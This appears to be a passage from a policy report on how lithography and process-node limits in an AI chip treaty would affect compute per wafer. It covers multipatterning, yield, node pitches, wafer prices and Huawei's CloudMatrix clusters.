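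Self-aligned methods need only one exposure to make the lines, so a treaty clause that limited the number of exposures per layer would restrict litho-etch-litho-etch and the cut masks but still allow the spacer steps that multiply the lines. The clause would have to cover those steps too, or limit the finished pitch.

### How extra steps lower yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Each mask adds coating, exposure, etching and cleaning steps, any of which can leave a particle or flaw that ruins a die.

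Suppose that each mask and its process steps ruin the same share p of the dies, independently of the other masks. After n masks, a share (1 − p)^n of the dies survives. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates that TSMC's 5 nm process takes 81 masks with EUV and would take 115 without it, based on the bars of a graph that TSMC showed at a conference in 2019.

| Dies lost per mask | Yield with 81 masks | Yield with 115 masks |
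|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 56% |
| 1% | 44% | 31% |

If the loss is 0.1 percent per mask on a small phone die, the extra 34 masks hardly reduce the yield. But a die with eight times the area, about the size of a large AI processor, is roughly eight times as likely to have a defect introduced at each step. The loss per mask rises to about 0.8 percent, and the yield falls to 52 percent with EUV and 40 percent without it. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume an EUV mask is no riskier than an immersion mask and ignore the spare circuits that let companies sell a large die with a few defects.

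Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with another, and TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) ties smaller overlay errors directly to higher yields. ASML (2017) gave an overlay of 2.5 nm for wafers that pass between DUV and EUV scanners. If two litho-etch rounds were misaligned by that much at a pitch of 40 nm, where the gaps should be 20 nm wide, one gap would shrink to 17.5 nm and the next would grow to 22.5 nm. At a pitch of 28 nm, the same error would take 18 percent off a 14 nm gap. If the fab needs a third mask and aligns both later masks to the first, their errors combine, and the second and third patterns may be √2 × 2.5 = 3.5 nm out of line with each other.

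Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* explains that performance declines gradually as errors grow in the transistor layers, but metal-layer yield can collapse once errors exceed what the design allows for. A fab with good yields at one pitch may therefore have very poor yields at a slightly smaller one.

TSMC's processes give some evidence that a long sequence of immersion steps makes good yields harder to reach, but that an experienced fab can reach them. In its 2019 annual report, TSMC said that its 6 nm process, which uses EUV to reduce the number of masks, could achieve better yields and shorter production cycles than its 7 nm process on the same products. But WikiChip Fuse, which estimates that the 7 nm process took about 87 masks, reports that its defects fell faster than on any earlier TSMC node.

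### Which nodes need which method

In a modern transistor, current flows through fins, which are thin upright ridges of silicon. A gate, a strip across the fins, switches the current on and off. Layers of metal lines above connect the transistors. The printing method a node needs depends on the pitches of its fins, gates and tightest metal lines.

Chips at 28 nm have flat transistors without fins, and engineers commonly put the gate pitch at a little under 120 nm and the tightest metal pitch at about 90 nm. WikiChip Fuse lists a gate pitch of 90 nm and a metal pitch of 64 nm for TSMC's 16 nm node. WikiChip's figures for the 14 nm node of GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, imply a fin pitch of 48 nm and a gate pitch of 78 nm. Angstronomics reports the 5 nm pitches below for TSMC, mostly from microscope images of an Apple phone processor. The 28 nm mask count comes from AnandTech's *Early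 TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*.

| Node | Fin pitch | Gate pitch | Tightest metal pitch | Method needed without EUV | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | No fins | Just under 120 nm | About 90 nm | Single exposures | 30–40 |
| 16/14 nm | 48 nm | 78–90 nm | 64 nm | Double patterning for fins and metal | About 60 |
| 7 nm (TSMC) | 30 nm | 57 nm | 40 nm | Quadruple for fins, double for gates and metal | About 87 |
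| 5 nm (TSMC) | 28 nm | 51 nm | 28 nm | Quadruple for fins and the tightest metal, double for gates | About 115 (81 with EUV) |

The best place for a limit based on physics is between the top two rows. An immersion scanner can print the lines of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure, but not the metal lines of a 16 nm chip, because their 64 nm pitch is below the 71.5 nm floor for single exposures. Better software or more skilled engineers can't lower that floor. A treaty could replace the label "28 nm" with a minimum pitch of about 76 nm for every layer, which a fab could meet using only single exposures.

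A weaker boundary lies at a pitch of 38 nm, the finest that double patterning can print. TSMC's 7 nm process has features close to this limit on both sides, with metal lines at a 40 nm pitch and fins at 30 nm. The fins would put the process, as TSMC designed it, in breach of a treaty that allowed double patterning but banned quadruple patterning. A fab could respond by spacing the fins at 38 nm. The standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic, is eight fin pitches tall in TSMC's densest 7 nm version, so it would grow from 240 to 304 nm. About a fifth fewer transistors would fit in the same area unless the designers found a more compact layout, but this wouldn't take the fab back to 16 nm.

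The table does not separate what EUV makes possible from what it only makes easier. Immersion scanners can print all the 7 nm pitches.

### TSMC's 7 nm process without EUV

In eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer, said chipmakers would need EUV to make 7 nm chips cost-effectively. Without it, he said, some layers would take as many as 13 passes through an immersion scanner. ASML wanted to sell EUV machines, but he was right that multipatterning is expensive.

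TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in April 2018, using immersion DUV throughout. It limited the extra passes by choosing pitches to suit its scanners. WikiChip Fuse reports that TSMC stopped shrinking the metal pitch at 40 nm so that double patterning would be enough. The five lowest metal layers have that pitch, and the next five have a pitch of 76 nm, which takes a single exposure. The layers above them are coarser still. Only the fins needed quadruple patterning.

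TSMC's 7 nm chips were an ordinary commercial product line. Shilov (2018), in *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*, reports that 18 customer designs were already complete and that TSMC expected more than 50 by the end of the year. TSMC's co-chief executive, C. C. Wei, listed AI among the uses. Shilov also notes that TSMC could make the chips with its existing tools, although multipatterning made production slower and more expensive. According to Tom's Hardware, 7 nm production takes up to 34 patterning steps with multipatterning, compared with nine with EUV.

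A treaty that banned only EUV would therefore still let a well-equipped fab make 7 nm chips in large numbers. It would allow TSMC's original 7 nm process but prohibit the later versions of that generation, because TSMC introduced EUV on selected layers of its second 7 nm process and in its 6 nm process.

Other fabs with immersion scanners may not be able to repeat TSMC's success. TSMC had access to the best etching, deposition and measuring equipment, and years of experience with earlier nodes. SMIC, which works under export controls, has had more difficulty.

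### Which layers become hard at 5 nm

Between TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm nodes, the fin pitch falls only from 30 to 28 nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 51 nm, so the methods used to print fins and gates at 7 nm would also work at 5 nm. The tightest metal pitch falls further, from 40 to 28 nm, crossing the 38 nm boundary.

TSMC used EUV mainly where immersion had become most laborious, which was in the metal lines, cuts, contacts and vias, according to WikiChip Fuse. Contacts and vias are small metal-filled holes that connect one layer to the next. Spacers work well for fins because fins are long parallel ridges at a regular pitch. But metal lines need breaks at exact places, and with the lines only 28 nm apart, a cut has to break one line without damaging its neighbours. Holes are even harder to make with spacers, which naturally produce lines. A fab without EUV would have to split a dense set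 of holes between several masks and align each mask with the layers above and below.

Dick James, a contributing editor at Semiconductor Digest, used a published TSMC image to examine how one metal layer could be patterned. At an estimated pitch of 30 nm, the layer would need quadruple patterning or three litho-etch rounds, plus a couple of cut masks. In the image, TSMC compares five immersion masks with one EUV mask.

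TSMC's claims for the whole chip vary a little. Its paper says that more than ten EUV layers each replace at least four immersion layers, while SemiWiki reports that the TSMC speaker who presented it said each replaces more than three. Both fit the estimated saving of 34 masks, which would require 11 EUV masks to replace about four immersion masks each, or the 15 that SemiWiki thinks likely to replace a little over three each. SemiWiki puts the total at 70 masks rather than 81, but TSMC's graph showed only ratios, and the two analysts started from different baselines. On WikiChip Fuse's reading of those ratios, 5 nm would take about 40 percent more masks without EUV than with it.

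Writers disagree about whether fabs can go below 7 nm without EUV. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says immersion DUV can reach 7 nm, but that China cannot effectively pursue smaller nodes without EUV. TrendForce says DUV's cost and yield problems become increasingly hard to sustain below 7 nm. Chen thinks DUV can reach 5 nm, and points out that TSMC showed a DUV version of its 5 nm standard cell in 2019. The cell in TSMC's finished chips is 210 nm tall and fits six metal lines at a pitch of 35 nm. The DUV version would have fit five and a half lines at a pitch of 38 nm, which is just within the limit of double patterning.

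Chen's argument works for those routing lines. But Angstronomics also found a lower metal layer at 28 nm, which would still need quadruple patterning or a looser design, and the contacts and vias would still have to be patterned. So 5 nm without EUV looks possible but expensive, with the cost depending mostly on the fab's overlay and yield. SMIC has already gone part of the way. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a SMIC process with metal lines at a 32.5 nm pitch.

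A treaty could try to stop this progress by setting a minimum metal pitch of 38 nm. The rule would allow TSMC's first 7 nm process, at 40 nm, and forbid its 5 nm process and SMIC's newest one. But minimum metal pitch is a poor measure of how advanced a chip is. Intel's 18A, a much newer process that does use EUV, has a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm in the chips it ships, which is wider than that of SMIC's newest process. Angstronomics found that Intel's earlier "Intel 4" process fits about a third more transistors into a given area than the comparable high-performance version of TSMC's 5 nm, despite a wider metal pitch, because Intel arranged the parts of each cell more tightly. A fab held to 38 nm could keep making denser chips with similar rearrangements.

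## How much AI compute does a wafer lose under each limit?

With equally good chip designs and equal yields, a wafer made under a 28 nm ceiling would provide about 8 percent of the computing power of a wafer from a 5 nm fab. A wafer made under an EUV ban, on something like TSMC's original 7 nm process, would provide about half. Both figures are rough, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 percent. These losses are much smaller than a comparison of old and new AI chips would suggest, because much of the difference between those chips comes from better design.

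### From wafer to computing power

The computing power a fab gets from one wafer is the product of three numbers:

compute per wafer = dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

The number of dies depends on geometry. For a wafer with usable diameter d and a die with area A, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of one die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim.

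Nvidia's H100, for example, has a die area of 814 mm², according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. The wafer is 300 mm across, but Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, which leaves a diameter of 294 mm. The first term is then 83.4 and the second 22.9, a difference of 60.5, so the wafer holds 60 whole dies.

Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50 and 85 percent, with larger dies at the lower end. At 60 percent, 36 of the 60 dies work. Each can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second (989 TFLOPS), so the wafer provides about 35,600 TFLOPS, or 36 H100-equivalents. One or two of those dies may be lost in packaging, where Epoch AI estimates yields of 95 to 99 percent for chips of this type.

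The H100 draws up to 700 watts. Dividing that by its TFLOPS gives its energy per operation, 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

### What Nvidia's chips achieve on each node

The table applies the same arithmetic to six Nvidia chips. It leaves out yield, so the last column shows what a wafer with no defective chips would provide. One petaflop (PFLOPS) is 1,000 TFLOPS.

| Chip | Node | Die area | 16-bit TFLOPS | Power | Picojoules per operation | PFLOPS per wafer before yield losses |
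|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 nm | 610 mm² | 21.2 | 300 W | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 125 | 300 W | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 312 | 400 W | 1.3 | 18 |
| H100 | 5 nm class | 814 mm² | 989 | 700 W | 0.71 | 59 |
| B200 | 5 nm class | 2 × about 800 mm² | about 2,500 | about 1,000 W | about 0.4 | about 76 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 2 × about 800 mm² | about 4,000 | 1,800–2,300 W | 0.45–0.58 | about 122 |

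The P100 and V100 figures come from Nvidia (2017) and Nvidia's P100 datasheet. The A100 figures come from Zhang's *H100 white paper*, which reproduces Nvidia's own comparison, and the A100 die area is the commonly given figure. The 16-bit rates for the H100 and Rubin come from Lockwood's reference pages on Nvidia hardware.

The last two rows are less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) lists Blackwell, the B200's generation, at 10 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. The table assumes a quarter of that for 16-bit arithmetic, because halving the length of the numbers has usually doubled the speed of Nvidia's chips. The B200's power is Epoch AI's round figure for a current AI chip, and Rubin's comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weaker source.

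All the rates are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, twice the figure in the table, because that rate applies when the data contain enough zeros for the chip to skip half the multiplications. Comparing an old chip's dense rate with a new chip's advertised rate would therefore overstate the progress by a factor of two.

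On these figures, a wafer of H100s provides 33 times as much computing power as a wafer of P100s. A 16 nm ceiling would remove less than the 97 percent of compute per wafer that this ratio suggests, because the P100 is a 2016 design and a fab under a treaty could make newer 16 nm designs instead.

### How much of the gain came from design

The P100 and V100 show the problem most clearly. TSMC made the P100 at 16 nm and the V100 at 12 nm, a refinement of the same process. Transistor density rose by only 3 percent, from 25.1 to 25.9 million per square millimetre. Yet the rate of 16-bit arithmetic rose almost sixfold at the same 300 watts.

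Most of that gain came from Tensor Cores, circuits that Nvidia added to the V100 for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A Tensor Core does 64 of these multiply-adds every clock cycle, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores. Larkin (2018), in *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*, reports that the V100 is 12 times as fast as the P100 at training neural networks but only 1.5 times as fast at ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The first figure compares mostly 16-bit arithmetic on the V100 with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100. Much of the 1.5-fold gain comes from the V100's larger die, which has a third more area.

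Multiplying the increase in transistors by the increase in clock speed gives a rough estimate of how much of a performance gain came from process, and the rest can be attributed to design.

| Step | Gain in 16-bit rate per chip | More transistors and faster clock | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (16 to 12 nm) | 5.9× | 1.4× | 4.1× |
| V100 to A100 (12 to 7 nm) | 2.5× | 2.4× | 1.05× |
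| A100 to H100 (7 to 5 nm) | 3.2× | 1.9× | 1.7× |

The split is crude, since a better circuit may be possible only because the new node supplies spare transistors. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* attributes the last step to Tensor Cores that do twice as much per clock cycle and to a clock about 30 percent faster. The wider Tensor Cores are a design change, but they also use many of the extra transistors that the 5 nm process made room for.

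Chip design also improves within a node. Nvidia's K40 and M40 both used a 28 nm process, but the later M40 did 25 percent more 32-bit arithmetic per square millimetre of chip.

### A modern design on an older node

A better test is to imagine the H100's design redrawn for each older node, with the same die size, the same yield, and memory fast enough to keep the chip busy. Computing power per wafer then depends on how many transistors fit in a given area and how fast they can run.

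Nvidia's chips give one estimate of how transistor density and clock speed scale. The M40, P100, A100 and H100 hold 13, 25, 66 and 98 million transistors per square millimetre and run at 1.11, 1.48, 1.41 and 1.78 GHz, respectively. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives the other estimate in a table of how area, speed and power change from 16 nm to 3 nm. It shows steeper scaling than Nvidia's products do, partly because real chips contain memory and input-output circuits, which shrink less than logic does.

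| Node | Density, Nvidia chips | Density, *Defying Moore* | Clock, Nvidia chips | Clock, *Defying Moore* | Compute per wafer, 5 nm = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 14% | 10% | 63% | 31% | 8% (3–14%) |
| 16/14 nm | 26% | 19% | 83% | 41% | 21% (8–26%) |
| 7 nm | 67% | 55% | 79% | 69% | 53% (38–67%) |
| 5 nm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle estimate multiplies the density and clock of Nvidia's chips. The low end uses both steeper figures. The high end uses Nvidia's density and assumes engineers could keep the H100's clock speed on the older node, which seems optimistic at 28 nm. *Defying Moore* does not cover 28 nm, so its entries in that row are the 16 nm figures scaled by the ratio between the M40 and the P100.

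Energy use differs less between nodes. According to *Defying Moore*, an operation at the same clock speed takes about 1.4 times as much energy at 7 nm as at 5 nm, 2.3 times as much at 12 nm and 3 times as much at 16 nm. The 28 nm M40 used 1.3 times as much energy per 32-bit operation as the 16 nm P100. That probably understates the effect of the process, because the P100 also has many 64-bit units that the M40 mostly lacks. If the true factor is between 1.3 and 2, a 28 nm chip would need four to six times as much energy per operation as a 5 nm chip.

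These chips would not overheat. At the same clock speed, a 16 nm die would have about a quarter of the H100's transistors and use three times the energy per operation, so it would do a quarter of the work and draw roughly three-quarters of the power.

### What each limit would leave

Most AI chips are made on TSMC's 5 nm node, so 5 nm is a fair baseline for today's production. But the leading designers are moving to 3 nm, and Rubin does about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per wafer as the B200. The scaling figures in *Defying Moore* imply a similar gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times. The next table uses both nodes as baselines.

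| Limit | Best process left | Compute per wafer against 5 nm | Against 3 nm | H100-equivalents per wafer | Energy per operation against 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV ban | 7 nm | 53% (38–67%) | 33% | 19 | 1.4× |
| EUV ban, no quadruple patterning | 7 nm with wider-spaced fins | 42% (30–53%) | 26% | 15 | 1.4× or slightly more |
| EUV ban, metal pitch no finer than 64 nm | 16/14 nm | 21% (8–26%) | 13% | 8 | about 3× |
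| 28 nm ceiling, or single exposures only | 28 nm | 8% (3–14%) | 5% | 3 | 4–6× |

All the H100-equivalent figures are based on an assumed 60 percent yield. The second row uses the earlier estimate that wider-spaced fins would leave TSMC's 7 nm process with about a fifth fewer transistors.

The EUV ban removes the least compute per wafer. It would remove even less than the first row shows if a fab mastered 5 nm without EUV and so kept the full density. The wording of a multipatterning clause matters more, because a wafer would keep about 15 H100-equivalents if the clause allowed all double patterning but only about three if it allowed only single exposures.

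### Wafer prices and the CSET model

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated what TSMC charged for a wafer at each node and what one large AI chip would cost as a result. The figures below come from CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. Dividing the wafer price by the cost of one chip gives the number of chips per wafer.

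| Node | CSET wafer price, 2020 | CSET price per chip | Implied chips per wafer | Epoch AI wafer price (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 | – |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 | – |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 | – |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 | $17,500 ($16,000–19,000) |
| 4 nm | – | – | – | $18,500 ($16,000–20,000) |
| 3 nm | – | – | – | $20,000 ($17,000–22,000) |

CSET's chip counts make sense only if it kept the number of transistors per chip fixed, which makes chips larger on older nodes. On that reading, a 16/12 nm wafer holds 17 percent as many chips as a 5 nm wafer, and a 7 nm wafer holds 56 percent as many. Both figures are close to the density estimates above, although CSET made its estimates before the H100 existed.

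CSET's price estimates are less reliable. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argued that they were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. CSET applied the same ratios of costs and profit to every node and wrote off about 25 percent of the remaining capital each year. TSMC writes off its equipment in equal parts over five years, after which a wafer costs less than half as much to make. Jones sells a competing cost model, but the errors he identified are specific, and TSMC's accounts support him on depreciation. These errors affect the dollar figures but not the chip counts.

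Epoch AI's current price estimates don't cover nodes older than 5 nm. *Defying Moore* puts a 5 nm wafer at 2.11 times the price of a 12 nm wafer and 1.25 times the price of a 7 nm wafer. Applying those ratios to Epoch AI's 5 nm price gives about $8,300 at 12 nm and $14,000 at 7 nm, far above CSET's figures. Across the two sets of prices, silicon for the same amount of computing would cost 1.0 to 1.5 times as much at 7 nm as at 5 nm, and 1.1 to 2.2 times as much at 16/14 nm. A 28 nm wafer would have to cost less than about $1,500 to match a 5 nm wafer's silicon cost per unit of computing.

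So the limits above 28 nm would add little burden through price alone. The silicon in an H100 costs only about $500 anyway, since a $17,500 wafer yields 36 working dies. The main burden on the state would be the number of wafers it had to process and the electricity it had to supply.

CSET's *AI Chips* reached a harsher conclusion, that older AI chips bring costs and slowdowns at least ten times those of the newest ones, mainly because of electricity. That is fair for old products, since the P100 uses 20 times as much energy per operation as the H100. But a new chip designed for the P100's node would use perhaps three times as much as the H100, which would be a burden but probably not a prohibitive one for a government that wants the chips.

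### Yield and die size

The estimates so far assume equal yields, which probably overstates the loss under a 28 nm ceiling and may understate it under an EUV ban. A 28 nm process needs less than half as many masks as a 5 nm process with EUV, so it should yield better. If 85 percent of its dies worked and only 60 percent of the 5 nm dies did, its compute per wafer would rise from 8 to 12 percent of the 5 nm level. A 7 nm process without EUV could yield worse than the 5 nm process. If its yield were half as high, an EUV ban would leave 26 percent of the compute per wafer rather than 53 percent.

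Yield also depends on die size. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies without defects is e^(−A·D), where A is the die's area in square centimetres. A 60 percent yield on the H100's die corresponds to about 0.06 defects per square centimetre. The table shows how much working silicon a wafer would provide, in H100-sized dies, if designers kept the die whole or divided it into smaller ones.

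| Defects per cm² | One die of 814 mm² | Two dies of 407 mm² | Four dies of 204 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 36 | 52 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 20 | 39 |

A fab with 0.3 defects per square centimetre gets about a seventh as much compute from each wafer as a fab with 0.06 if both make whole dies, and more than three-fifths as much if both make dies a quarter of the size. Smaller dies also fit the round wafer better. However, they have to exchange data through the package, which takes extra area, power and packaging capacity.

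Spare circuits further reduce the compute lost to low yields. The Next Platform's *Nvidia’s Tesla Volta GPU Is The Beast Of The Datacenter* reports that Nvidia sold the V100 with only 80 of its 84 processing blocks switched on. A fab with bad yields could switch off more. SMIC's yields are still an important unknown for an EUV ban, but lower yields would not reduce compute proportionally.

### Number formats

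A chip can do more arithmetic each second with shorter numbers, because the circuits that multiply them are smaller and there is less data to move. The H100 does 8-bit operations at twice the rate of 16-bit ones. Rubin does about 35 petaflops in dense 4-bit arithmetic, nearly nine times its 16-bit rate.

The apparent effect of a node can depend heavily on which number formats are compared. A wafer of Rubin chips provides 16 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a wafer of V100s, but the ratio rises to about 140 if Rubin's 4-bit rate is compared with the V100's 16-bit rate. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* attributes Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic to 1.4 times as many processing blocks, a 25 percent faster clock and Tensor Cores twice as wide. The doubled width does not speed up 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin's gain is only about 1.6-fold.

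*Defying Moore* points out that the benefits of shorter number formats do not depend on the process. A designer could put 4-bit multipliers on a 28 nm chip. The percentages for each limit should therefore hold in any format, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same one and AI developers can tolerate the lost precision.

### Memory and chip design

*Defying Moore* itself estimates a much smaller loss from older nodes. It finds that large language models run at most 2.9 times as fast on 3 nm chips as on 12 nm chips, and 1.45 times as fast on 3 nm as on 7 nm. They run 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on 5 nm as on 12 nm, which would leave a 12 nm wafer with around 40 percent of a 5 nm wafer's useful output.

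The reason is memory. The article divides a chip's running time into work limited by arithmetic, work limited by the speed of memory, and work limited by delays. It then applies Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the time allows:

speedup = 1 / (memory share / 1 + arithmetic share / arithmetic gain + delay share / delay gain)

Memory has a gain of 1, meaning no speedup, because a chip made on an old node can use the same HBM. From 12 nm to 5 nm, the arithmetic gain is 8.9 and the delay gain is about 2.1. If the 12 nm chip spends 26 percent of its time on memory, 64 percent on arithmetic and 10 percent on delays, the overall speedup is 2.6. The model's predictions matched real chips reasonably well. It predicted that the A100 would run BERT, an early language model, 2.3 times as fast as the V100, and the measured figure was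 2.1.

The answer depends almost entirely on the memory share. At 5 percent memory and 95 percent arithmetic, the same formula gives 6.4. The higher figure is probably more accurate for training very large models, which involves big matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units busy. Generating text for users depends more on memory, so a node ceiling would slow it less. An old-node chip would need as much HBM as a modern one to get this benefit, and would do less computing with it.

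*Defying Moore* makes a bolder claim for Galileo, a specialised 12 nm design that gives up much of a graphics processor's flexibility. The large version measures 830 mm², runs at 2.4 GHz and reaches 590 TFLOPS at 16 bits. In simulation, it ran a standard set of AI benchmarks 1.1 times as fast as the H100 in training and 1.4 times as fast in inference (running a finished model), although it was slower at training BERT. The article lists the H100 at 756 TFLOPS, which is the rate of the slower plug-in card. Galileo's 590 TFLOPS per die is 60 percent of the H100's full 989 TFLOPS.

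Those results come from a model of a chip, and many of Nvidia's challengers have failed at writing software for their new designs. A competitor could also build Galileo at 5 nm and restore much of the gap. Still, a treaty drafter who wants to cap a state's total computing, not just its position relative to rivals, has to take the possibility seriously.

Under a ceiling at 16/14 nm or older, the estimate depends most on the assumed quality of the chip design. On nearly the same process, a wafer provides 3 percent of an H100 wafer's compute with the P100, 13 percent with the V100, 21 percent with the H100's design redrawn for the older process, and perhaps 59 percent with Galileo. This twentyfold range is wider than the effect of yield, number format or memory. Under an EUV ban, which reduces compute per wafer by only about a factor of two, yield matters more than design quality. A process-node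 ceiling limits neither design quality nor yield, so the compute that a permitted wafer provides could keep rising for years unless the treaty also restricted chip design, as Article VIII of the MIRI draft would.

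## Can more wafers, more power and better packaging make up the loss?

A node ceiling limits how much computing a state gets from each wafer, but the state can process more wafers. This works well for a single large cluster, since one large fab could make the processor dies for 100,000 H100-equivalents at 28 nm in about three weeks. Replacing all the AI chips made worldwide in 2025 with 28 nm chips would be much harder, and packaging would probably run short before electricity did.

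### How many older wafers match a modern cluster?

By the earlier estimates, a wafer provides about 36 H100-equivalents at 5 nm, 19 at 7 nm, 8 at 16/14 nm and 3 at 28 nm. The table uses the unrounded figures, and its ranges come from the uncertainty in those estimates. The power column covers only the AI chips, at 700 watts for each H100-equivalent at 5 nm. Servers, networks and cooling would need additional power.

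| Process | Wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Wafers a year to match 2025's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 2,800 | 70 MW | 0.4 million |
| 7 nm | 5,200 (4,100–7,300) | 100 MW | 0.75 million (0.6–1.1) |
| 16/14 nm | 13,000 (11,000–35,000) | 210 MW | 1.9 million (1.5–5) |
| 28 nm | 35,000 (20,000–93,000) | 280–420 MW | 5 million (2.9–13) |

The last column starts from an estimate by Epoch AI that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 percent of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. That is about 400,000 wafers, all counted as 5 nm in the table. The estimate leaves out several smaller designers and Huawei, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* does not track.

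TrendForce reports that the Chinese chipmaker Nexchip finished developing its 28 nm process in March 2026 and plans a fab for 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nm. If the whole fab ran 28 nm logic, it would process the cluster's 35,000 wafers in 19 days. Epoch AI estimates that chips ship roughly 16 weeks after their dies are made.

The share of existing capacity this would take is harder to estimate. According to figures from the industry association SEMI, cited by SemiMedia, China's capacity was 8.85 million wafers a month in 2024 and was expected to reach 10.1 million in 2025. These totals cover every node and product, including memory. SEMI normally converts its totals into 200 mm wafers. If it did so here, 10.1 million equals about 4.5 million of the 300 mm wafers that 28 nm fabs use.

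Only some of those lines could make AI chips. The OECD notes that the main industry datasets don't break capacity down by type of process, and that two fabs at the same node may not be interchangeable. A company that needs a 40 nm process for power-management chips, for example, gets little use from a 40 nm process tuned for radio chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of China's capacity, or 450,000 wafers a month, could run 28 nm logic. The cluster would take 8 percent of one month's output. Matching the world's AI chips of 2025 would take about 420,000 wafers every month, or 93 percent of China's 28 nm capacity. TrendForce has forecast that China will have a third of the world's mature-node capacity by 2027. If China has the same share of 28 nm capacity, matching those chips would take nearly a third of the world's 28 nm output.

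There may be little idle capacity for making the extra wafers. I-Connect007 reports that the ten largest contract chipmakers are running their 200 mm lines at nearly 90 percent of capacity in 2026, and TrendForce's *Wafer Fabrication / Foundry* (2026) described mature-node capacity as tight in November. However, SemiMedia reports a forecast that fabs worldwide will run at around 70 percent of capacity through 2030. If mature-node capacity stays tight, a government that wanted AI chips in bulk would have to build more fabs or take wafers from display drivers, image sensors and the microcontrollers in cars. Chinese companies already account for nearly 70 percent of the expansion in 300 mm mature-node capacity.

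Under a worldwide ceiling, today's 3 to 5 nm fabs also couldn't legally make chips until they switched to older processes. If they kept processing the same number of wafers after switching, matching today's AI output would take 23 percent of those wafers at 7 nm, 57 percent at 16/14 nm and 150 percent at 28 nm. Phone and laptop makers would be competing for the same wafers.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

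Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips, has already tried to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips to work as one computer. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but the CloudMatrix has five times as many chips.

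The Huawei system reaches 300 petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic, about as much as 300 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the Nvidia rack at about 180 petaflops. The Huawei system also has 3.6 times the rack's memory capacity and 2.1 times its memory bandwidth, but it draws 4.1 times as much power. It therefore uses 2.5 times as much energy per operation according to Patel and colleagues, or 2.3 times as much according to Tom's Hardware.

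The older process explains only part of that penalty, since moving the same design from 5 nm to 7 nm should raise energy per operation by a factor of about 1.4. The rest comes from differences in chip design, memory and networking. Huawei had to spread the system over 16 racks, four of them full of switches, and join them with 6,912 optical transceivers.

The chips seem to deliver most of their rated speed on simple work. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that 8-bit matrix multiplication reached 77 to 83 percent of a die's theoretical maximum speed in Huawei's own tests. Those tests ran on one die at a time, so they don't measure how much speed is lost when hundreds of chips work on one model.

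CloudMatrix is good evidence that engineers can build a competitive machine from 7 nm chips, but poor evidence that a state under an EUV ban could make the chips itself. Patel and colleagues say that TSMC made the vast majority of the Ascend 910B and 910C dies, and that Huawei got around American sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Most of the memory came from Samsung.

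Huawei has continued with the same approach. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at the company's annual conference, Xu (2025) announced the Atlas 950, which has up to 8,192 newer Ascend chips and provides 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in 8-bit arithmetic. He said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, but it uses nearly 57 times as many processors as the NVL144's 144. Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, compares the two companies' systems by floor space. Huawei's provides 16 exaflops of 4-bit arithmetic in 160 cabinets, while Nvidia's provides 18 exaflops in five cabinets.

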